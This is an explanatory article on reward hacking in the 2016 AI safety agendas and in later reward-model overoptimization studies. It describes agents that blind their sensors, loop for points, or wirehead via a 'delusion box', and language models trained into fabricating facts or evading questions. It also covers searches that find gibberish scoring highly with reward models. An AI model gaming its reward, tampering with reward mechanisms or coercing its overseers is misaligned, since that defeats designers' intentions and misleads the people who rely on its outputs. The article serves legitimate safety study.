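# Reward hacking and adversarial reward functions in the 2016 machine learning safety agendas

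## The two research agendas of 2016 and their vocabulary

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system trained towards a score earns a high one by satisfying the scoring rule literally while defeating what its designers wanted. In the summer of 2016, two groups of researchers presented this failure and several related ones as a subject for technical work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley, appeared in June. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, followed in July and surveyed eight open problems with systems much more capable than those of the day.

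Both groups held that as a system gets better at raising its score, it also gets better at finding mistakes in the scoring rule. They expected the same problem with scoring rules that a machine had learned from data. This was an unusual worry in 2016, because few systems had such rules.

### Reinforcement learning and the cleaning robot

The main setting for both agendas is reinforcement learning. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training adjusts the policy over many trials so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

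Designers who train an agent by scoring its results do not have to know how to do the task themselves, and the agent may find a method that nobody had thought of. Taylor and colleagues call this capacity for surprise "a feature, not a bug", but add that a system good at finding unexpected solutions is also good at finding loopholes.

The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want the office to be clean, but the robot can observe the office only through its camera. If they reward it for not seeing any messes, it can earn a high reward by blocking the camera.

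As an invented example, suppose that the office starts with ten messes, that the robot can clear one a minute, and that at the end of each minute it loses one point for every mess its camera shows. A robot that cleans steadily loses 9 points after the first minute, 8 after the second, and 45 in total by the time the office is clean. A robot that shuts its eyes at the start loses nothing. If the robots instead lost points for the messes actually on the floor, the first would still lose 45 over the same ten minutes, but the second would lose 100. This second score is the true reward, meaning the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome fully and correctly. Training uses only the score based on the camera, so it favors the robot that shuts its eyes.

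Changing the rule tends to give the robot a different way to exploit it. If the designers reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, it can make new messes and clean those. If they penalize it for closing its eyes, it can cover the dirt with something its camera cannot see through. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, gives this last example. In each of these cases the robot has done what its training rewarded, so it has not malfunctioned. Nothing in the training distinguishes legitimate sources of reward from mistaken ones.

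### Adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

Two findings from the machine learning of the preceding years shaped how both groups thought about rewards.

The first was the adversarial example, an input that someone constructs, or finds by search, to make a trained model give a badly wrong answer. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk on the institute's agenda, recounts the standard illustration. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a picture that an image classifier had correctly labeled a panda, with 57% confidence, and made a tiny change to it. The classifier then labeled the picture a gibbon, with 99% confidence. Random noise of the same size would be unlikely to do this, but the researchers had calculated the change from the network itself to push its answer the wrong way. Developers could add such pictures to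 the training data with the right labels, but Taylor and colleagues pointed out that many models, including the neural networks of the time, would still have further adversarial examples afterwards. A neural network that supplies the reward may have the same weakness.

The second was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two models that train against each other. In MIRI's account, one model, the imitator, is trained to produce the kind of picture a human would draw. The other, the distinguisher, guesses whether a picture came from the human or the imitator. Training makes the distinguisher's guesses more accurate and adjusts the imitator so that more of its pictures pass as human. The imitator's score therefore comes from a model that keeps learning, unlike the office robot's reward, which comes from a fixed rule. Amodei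 and his co-authors had this difference in mind when they suggested turning the reward function into an agent of its own.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané wrote the June paper. OpenAI's short statement of June 21, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), describes the project as led by the Google Brain researchers and mentions that many people in machine learning had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, a question the paper was meant to answer. Olah complained that earlier discussion of AI risk had been mostly "very hypothetical and speculative", and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research.

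"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that arises from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It names five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, overseeing a system when good feedback is hard to obtain (scalable oversight), letting it explore safely while it learns, and keeping it reliable in conditions that differ from its training. For each problem, it proposes experiments that a laboratory could run with existing methods.

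"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classed reward hacking, together with side effects, as a problem of having the wrong objective function. A formal reward is an attempt to capture an informal intention, and an agent can game it with a solution that is valid in some literal sense but misses the intention. The paper's examples went beyond reinforcement learning. In one older experiment, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

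A skeptic could say that such stories have little in common, and that each records a designer who chose a bad objective and should have chosen a better one. Amodei and colleagues took up this objection directly, because if it were right there would be nothing here for machine learning research to study. They replied that the cases come from general causes, and listed six:

- the agent often sees only part of what it is supposed to bring about;
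- complicated systems offer more places for a bug in the reward;
- abstract goals may need learned models to represent them, and learned models have adversarial examples;
- a measure that normally tracks the goal can stop doing so under strong optimization (Goodhart's law);
- some measures feed on themselves, as when an ad system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular;
- some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent might tamper with it.

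A more careful designer would still face all six sources of reward hacking. This seems to show that the problem is general, but not that it is serious. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that in the simple systems of 2016 the problem might not occur at all, or that developers could correct it at little cost. For example, a company that notices a broken feedback loop in its ad placement loses some revenue and replaces the system. The paper says that reward hacking is likely to become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex. It offers ten preliminary defenses but warns that a full solution looks very difficult.

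### MIRI's agenda

MIRI's earlier work dealt mostly with the mathematics of idealized reasoning and decision-making. *Concrete Problems* remarked that MIRI had studied safety at a more philosophical level, with little application to modern machine learning. But in May 2016, some seven weeks before that paper appeared, MIRI (2016) had already announced a machine learning program and assigned half its research team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, to it for at least a year. The three wrote the July agenda with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of that agenda, explained that the new work would help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and descended fairly directly from the methods of the day.

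The first five of the eight topics are how a system can detect when its training data leave a question open, imitate people at difficult tasks, act in ways an overseer can assess, pursue goals about the world instead of its sensor readings, and learn concepts that leave out strange edge cases. The other three are how to limit the system's side effects, make it stop when a job is done well enough, and remove its default incentives to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

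Several of these overlap with the June list, but the two agendas differ most in the standard a solution has to meet. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed, with guarantees such as a system making "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. For the long term, they ruled out any solution that depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. A cleaning robot that behaves well only because it has not yet found out that it can close its eyes would not meet that standard. Amodei and colleagues would have agreed that such a robot is fragile, but they were willing to count partial remedies as progress.

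The two groups were in close contact. Taylor and colleagues thanked Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, for seeding many of their initial ideas, and said he had strongly influenced their ideas on human imitation and the oversight problem. They also thanked Amodei and Olah, to a lesser extent. Agreement between the agendas is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had never spoken. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, the publication of *Concrete Problems* also led the institute to spend less time on outreach to the AI community at large and more on collaborations with researchers it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere.

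MIRI's agenda has no section called reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues use the term under their fourth topic, environmental goals, for a system that takes control of the physical mechanism that dispenses its reward. This is more usually called wireheading, and *Concrete Problems* treats it as only one of several forms of reward hacking. The narrower usage matters because the same passage says that the entire reward hacking problem can be seen as stemming from a failure to specify suitable environmental goals. That is plausible for wireheading, since a system whose goal really concerned the state of the office would gain nothing by seizing its own reward signal.

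It is less obvious that the remark covers reward hacking in the broader sense, and much of the rest turns up elsewhere in MIRI's list:

- Under conservative concepts, a system that has learned from examples what a screwdriver is goes on to make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheaper and still count.
- Under informed oversight, a program that writes novels for a human judge plagiarizes, since copying can be easier than catching the copy.
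- Under mild optimization, the worry is how hard a system searches in the first place, and the authors suggest building games with deliberate glitches to find out which agents can score well without exploiting them.

All three would count as reward hacking in the June paper's vocabulary. The match between "avoiding reward hacking" and environmental goals is rough, and a chart in MIRI's announcement pairs them with a symbol that stands for a sometimes very rough correspondence.

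According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute reduced its focus on the agenda's problems during 2017, finding them "less obviously tractable" than its other research, though still highly important. The researchers who had worked on them moved on to other projects.

### Learned rewards in 2016 and now

In 2016 rewards were usually written by a programmer or supplied by the environment. The well-known agents that played Atari video games trained on the game's score. Only a few research groups specialized in learned rewards, which are reward functions fitted to data such as human ratings or demonstrations, and Taylor and colleagues could cite only scattered examples. One was TAMER, a framework Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, in which a human rates the agent's actions and the agent pursues short-term approval. In 2014 Christian Daniel and colleagues extended this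 approach with active learning, which let the learner choose what to ask the human about, and improved on hand-written rewards in some robot tasks.

Inverse reinforcement learning was the other main line of work. The system watches someone perform a task and infers the reward function that person is roughly maximizing. Researchers had used the method to fly autonomous helicopters with human-level skill and had recently extended it to more complicated robot control. Taylor and colleagues thought its assumption that people maximize a reward function was faulty, because people are often irrational or ill-informed and do not reliably maximize anything.

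The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed show how early this work was. They suggested starting with standard toy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes to see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. Atari games would come next, perhaps with only a handful of requests to see the real score. They thought that training a model to predict rewards was probably quite feasible. Their concern that an agent might exploit such a model was a forecast, based on adversarial examples in image classifiers and on the ways agents had exploited hand-written rewards.

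Developers of large language models now routinely use learned rewards. They collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to those judgments, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. But no program can settle whether an answer is helpful or considerate, so developers still rely on learned rewards for such qualities.

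## Why optimizing a learned reward finds its errors

Designers need learned rewards for goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as keeping an office clean when a pile of paper on a desk may be rubbish or somebody's work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss such goals in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* under the heading "Abstract Rewards". They note that learned models have adversarial examples, and warn that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

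A dimension here is any respect in which one output can differ from another. A written answer can be longer or shorter, more or less confident, plain or full of bullet points, and can vary in thousands of other ways that have no name. The designer needs the learned reward to be roughly right along all of them, because optimization can exploit a single dimension along which the reward is much too high. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a January 2026 paper, describes a simple case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

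Amodei and colleagues spend only a few sentences on abstract rewards. Other passages in the two agendas supply most of the missing steps.

### What the training data leave out

One of these passages concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot's success is proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may use more than it needs or pour the bleach down the drain. The robots in the designer's records had used bleach only on dirt, so the designer couldn't tell from them that the measure would fail.

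Taylor and colleagues quote a more general statement from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. When a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, Russell says, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Variables are usually connected, so the optimizer will make an enormous change to one the objective ignores if that slightly improves its score, however much people care about that variable.

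A learned reward can leave a variable unconstrained even if nobody decided to leave it out. In MIRI's example of tiny screwdrivers, a system is trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The screwdrivers would all be of ordinary sizes, and the other objects might be hammers and spoons. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly while ignoring size, so no training example would teach it to reject a tiny screwdriver.

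Taylor and colleagues describe the gap as a lack of negative examples. The relevant negative examples are the strange objects an optimizer will produce when it maximizes the classifier's confidence, and the training set often represents them poorly. People who collect training data can hardly include these objects in advance, because the objects produced depend on the classifier's mistakes.

### How selection favors errors

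The argument can be put formally by splitting the learned reward of any output into two parts:

learned reward = true reward + error

The learned reward is the sum of an output's real quality and an error, which is positive where the learned reward is too high and negative where it is too low. A positive error raises the learned reward as much as an equal gain in real quality does, so a search for outputs with a high learned reward favors both. The easiest search to analyze is best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

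Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a mild case. Let the true reward and the error be independent, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected true reward of a candidate with learned reward s is then

s × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error)),

where V stands for the variance. If the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, so half of the apparent gain is error. The developer will be disappointed, but is still better off with a candidate that scores 4 than with one that scores 3. Under these assumptions, more search always helps.

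Rare, large errors behave differently. In an invented case, 999 in 1,000 candidates have no error and a true reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. The remaining 1 in 1,000 has a true reward of 0 but an error of +20. Candidates without error can't score above 10, so the search selects a flawed one whenever it finds one. The probability that a search over n candidates includes at least one flawed candidate is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

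| Candidates searched | Chance of a flawed one among them | Average learned reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 19.9 | 0.1 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward also rises at first, because the search is finding better candidates. It peaks at around 30 candidates and then falls almost to zero. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

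A developer who tested this learned reward in the usual way would probably judge it accurate. It is right on 99.9% of outputs, and its average error is 0.02. A developer who checked 100 outputs at random would have a 90% chance of finding no mistake. Errors that lower the score would hardly matter, because if a good candidate wrongly scored −20, the optimizer would pick the next best one.

Reinforcement learning can concentrate on rare errors in much the same way, even though it does not pick from a fixed list of candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two start with probabilities of 49% each, and the learned reward ranks them correctly. The third starts at 2% and is the least acceptable, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. Training multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/λ), where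 r is its reward and λ controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The third output overcomes its 49-to-2 disadvantage against a common one once its lead in reward exceeds about 3.2 times λ. It therefore stays rare when λ is large, but becomes the most common output as the developer lowers λ to get more improvement.

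Optimization can also search over prompts while leaving the model unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a paper of September 2026, cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a changed prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to mimic the right vocabulary, though the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Small errors that add up

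Each flawed candidate in the table had one large error. A learned reward can also go badly wrong through thousands of tiny errors, none of which would look like a defect by itself.

Consider a score that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of an image, by a weight and adds up the results. Let the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now shift every input by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds 0.001 to the score on average, and together they add

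10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.

If the shifts are too small to matter to a person, the true reward has not changed, and all ten points are error.

Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 in size, a random change typically moves the score by only about 0.1, a hundred times less than the chosen change. The advantage of choosing the directions grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so with 100 inputs it would be only tenfold. This is one reason the number of dimensions matters in the "Abstract Rewards" passage.

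The arithmetic for a simple weighted sum applies only approximately to a neural network, and only for changes small enough that the network responds almost in proportion. But it suggests why the calculated change to the panda picture could succeed where random noise would probably have failed.

### The difference from ordinary distribution shift

Machine learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training data. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, robustness to distributional shift, and give the example of a cleaning robot that learned its strategies in an office and then has to work on a factory floor. The errors of learned rewards could naturally be classed as the same problem, since a two-millimeter screwdriver is also unlike the training data.

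But on the factory floor, the unusual inputs come from outside and are unrelated to the robot's mistakes. The robot overrates some and underrates others, only as often as those inputs happen to occur. When a policy trains against a learned reward, the search produces the unusual inputs and keeps the ones on which the reward is too high. A flaw that affects one ordinary output in a thousand can end up affecting nearly all of the trained system's outputs.

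Taylor and colleagues nearly draw this distinction when they discuss a classifier that tells Soviet tanks from American ones. If the Soviets learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks, the data it receives depend on its own behavior, and statistical guarantees that assume otherwise no longer hold. They point out that spammers already change their messages in response to spam filters. An optimizer puts a learned reward in the same position as the spam filter, although it only increases the score, without any intent to deceive.

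Accuracy on held-out data reflects a learned reward's average error on ordinary outputs, but the result of training depends on the largest overestimates the trained system can reach. A developer therefore cannot show that the reward is safe to optimize by measuring held-out accuracy alone.

### Where the argument does not apply

Optimizing a learned reward does not always lead to bad results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that if the error is the same for every output, the learned reward still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and others (2025), who found that, depending on the conditions, the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

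Errors that vary are also fairly harmless if their size is limited. Suppose no error is larger than 1 in either direction. At worst, errors raise the winning candidate's score by 1 and lower the truly best candidate's score by 1, so the winner's true reward is at most 2 below the best available, however many candidates the search covers.

Even when errors have no upper limit, the largest one found can grow slowly as a search gets longer, if large errors are rare enough. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is only about 4.9 above. Searching a thousand times as long therefore raises the largest error by only about half. This is why true reward never declines in the normal-distribution case that Gao and colleagues analyze. They point out that any decline must come from errors with a different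 distribution or errors that depend systematically on the output.

A weak search may never find the learned reward's errors. In the table, a developer who stopped at 10 or 30 candidates would have seen little wrong with the results. Taylor and colleagues observe that many AI systems at the time were "mild optimizers" only because they lacked resources and capabilities, and they did not expect this protection to last.

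Finally, the policy may stay close to the outputs on which the reward was trained, where the reward's errors are small. Developers commonly do this by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) says that this penalty keeps the learned reward accurate but also limits how much the policy can learn. A later section covers limits on optimization as a defense.

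So the argument depends on whether learned rewards contain large positive errors that a practical search can reach, and this cannot be determined by arithmetic.

### The evidence available in 2016

In 2016, the evidence that optimizing a learned reward finds its errors was indirect. Researchers had found adversarial examples by deliberately trying to fool their classifiers, and the known cases of reward hacking involved hand-written rewards rather than learned ones.

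*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI in December 2016, describes the best-known of these cases, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

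The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

The boat race illustrates the same problem as the bleach example. People trying to win both hit targets and finish the race, but a strong search for points found a way to score by hitting targets without finishing. The game's programmers wrote the scoring rule, however, so the case provides little evidence about learned concepts. Clark and Amodei suggested, as a possible improvement, that an agent might infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warned that if neural networks did the inferring, adversarial examples could give the result "unnatural" regions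 of high reward that match no reasonable goal, though this was still a prediction at the time.

### Experiments with frozen rewards

A more direct test came the following year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the real reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to assign rewards that explained these choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

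e^A / (e^A + e^B).

If A's reward exceeds B's by 2, for example, the probability that A is preferred is 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the method allows the learned reward to be off by a constant, which is harmless. The comparisons provide no direct information about behavior that no one has been shown.

Normally, people kept comparing clips while the agent trained, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest behavior. Christiano and colleagues reported that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When they instead froze the reward model while the policy trained against it, the agent in Pong sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of playing well. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences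 and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on learned rewards in nine games and again reported some reward hacking, although the agents surpassed human play in two of the games.

These were observations of particular agents. Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward of many outputs, and human judgments are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons between answers to ordinary written instructions. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized language models against these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

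They did this both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward in best-of-n sampling closely followed the formula

gold reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly speaking, α measures how quickly optimization pays off at the start, and β how quickly the errors take over. The formula reaches its peak at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d, which gives a slower decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, where it still held.

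The decline was much gentler than in the invented table. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If the gold reward peaked at 100 candidates, its formula predicts that the whole gain would be lost at roughly five million candidates. The reward models in this experiment apparently did not make an enormous error on one output in a thousand, or at least not on outputs that ordinary sampling would find.

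Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the range covered by the training data. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.

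Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between learned and gold reward was also nearly the same. This suggests that a larger policy does not necessarily exploit a given reward model more, contrary to what one would expect from the 2016 claim by Taylor and colleagues that smarter systems can better find loopholes. The comparison covers only two sizes, however. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that models able to do so might break the trend.

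The gold reward was itself a learned model, so the experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Its description of overoptimization has still held up well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

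### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments show that true reward can fall or, more mildly, just stop rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the optimized score and the gold score at first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and was lower by step 600, while the optimized score continued rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

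Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found no such collapse. They trained small language models, of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, against reward models of similar size and defined true quality as the average score of two larger reward models. To express how much of the progress was illusory, they calculated

1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in learned reward).

The result is 0 if all of the gain is real and 1 if none of it is. At the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. The gold reward had leveled off without falling much, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their KL penalty. An exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a somewhat larger decline. This agrees fairly well with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much like stopping training early.

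The share of illusory gain also grew during training, from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600 in one run. If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, as in the mild case above, the share should have stayed about the same. The increase had a more systematic cause, which is visible in the experiment's two reward models.

One reward model came from the Qwen family and the other from the Llama family. Wang and colleagues had matched them so that both predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. Neither could tell true statements from false ones, but they made different mistakes. The Qwen reward model scored invented details above admissions of uncertainty. Policies trained against it made up facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, compared with 83% and 95% before this training. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to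 answers that looked diligent. Policies trained against it stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look things up. In one pairing, the share of correct answers to these questions fell from 35% to 2%.

The flat average had hidden that fall because the prompts used to measure the gold reward seldom raised such questions. The experiment also confirms the selection argument rather exactly, because training amplified only the mistakes that raised the score. Both reward models failed to penalize answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave such answers any extra reward, and the policies went along with wrong suggestions about as often after training as before.

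More preference data would presumably remove some of these mistakes, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far this can go. They start from an idealized model in which the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses. About all the others the data say nothing, so choosing one of them gives an average result, and the best that anyone can do is to find the best response among the 2M. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

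σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This ceiling rises slowly because of the logarithm. With p = 1 and no limit on K, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and searches over as many as 8,192 candidates. The highest gold reward rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless. With noisy labels, which are closer to what human raters produce, it explained about 95% to 96%, and a plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest reward model. The researchers located each peak using the gold reward, which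 developers do not have in practice. They also selected among samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) set out to find the worst errors, which none of the experiments above tried to do. They used reinforcement learning to search for text that a reward model would score highly, whether or not it meant anything. Their main target, from the Skywork series, had come first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For comparison, they had GPT-5 answer the same 100 prompts.

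The reward model gave the GPT-5 answers an average score of 17.5. Text from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and all 800 samples from the second version scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. The text was repeated fragments in several languages mixed with computer code, and no human reader would take it for an answer. A second reward model, built on Qwen, gave the GPT-5 answers an average of 8.1 and the text from the two versions of the search averages of 16.9 and 14.8.

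The high scores went to particular nonsense that the search had found, rather than to nonsense in general. Zhang and colleagues checked this by scoring random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. These averaged −3.4 on the main target, and none outscored a GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore gave nonsense low scores in general, even though it was trained on sensible answers, so ordinary distribution shift doesn't explain the high scores. Similarly, the chosen shifts in the 10,000-input example moved the score a hundred times further than random ones.

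The errors were also hard to detect in shorter outputs. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the first version of the search, its average score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers at every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about 7 to more than 30.

The result from Zhang and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a learned reward can have the "unnatural" regions that Clark and Amodei described. It is weaker evidence about normal training, because Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and deliberately moved the search away from natural language. Developers usually start from a model that writes sensible text and penalize it for drifting. Under these usual conditions, the policies trained by Wang and colleagues ended up producing invented facts and evasive answers in readable language.

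## Rewards tied to perception and the problem of deceived sensors

A reward function can score all its input correctly and still reward the wrong behavior, because the agent may control that input. Even if the office robot's reward function recognized messes perfectly, the robot could earn a full score by closing its eyes. More labeled pictures of messes would not help, because they would only improve how well the reward function recognizes messes in the images it receives, and a robot with its eyes closed provides no images.

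Amodei and colleagues describe this weakness under two of their six causes of reward hacking, which they call "partially observed goals" and "environmental embedding".

### Partially observed goals

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly, even if it sees only part of its surroundings. When the agent can check its results only through imperfect perceptions, as the office robot does through its camera, designers often end up rewarding the perception.

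Rewards tied to perception could in principle avoid the problem of deceived sensors. Amodei and colleagues point out that for any true objective there is an equivalent reward function that uses only the agent's actions and observations. Such a reward must depend on the whole history instead of just the current observation.

When a robot in the invented office sees the ten messes and then shuts its eyes, anyone could still infer from its history that the messes are there. If the robot loses a point each minute for every mess that its history makes probable, it loses 100 points by keeping its eyes shut for ten minutes, the same as under the true reward. Researchers use the term "belief state" for the probabilities that such a history supports.

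Computing this reward requires an accurate model of how the office changes and how each action affects the camera, including actions nobody foresaw, such as throwing a cloth over the dirt. Amodei and colleagues say that such a reward often depends on events far in the past and is too hard to use in practice.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

Environmental embedding is the problem that an agent may tamper with the physical device that computes its reward. Such a device computes even the score in a board game. Amodei and colleagues conclude that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function. They are especially concerned about systems in which a person provides the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

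In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) traces the name wireheading to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat could push a bar to send current through a wire to the reward center of its brain.

Both agendas cite the formal version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which introduced the delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

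Whether it does so depends on how probable it considers the box to be. Let P be that probability and r the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The first value exceeds the second when

P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from its real task will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists, if not earlier. If it expects an average of 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Success at the real task therefore delays the switch to the box, but an agent that explores its surroundings can eventually become sure enough to switch.

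Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. One had no reward signal and pursued a goal defined by its observations, but it would still use the box whenever producing the right observations that way took less time than achieving the goal. A second, which tried to predict its inputs, would use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only the third, which sought new knowledge about its environment, would avoid constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from the information it sought. So removing the reward signal does not solve the problem if the objective still concerns the agent's inputs.

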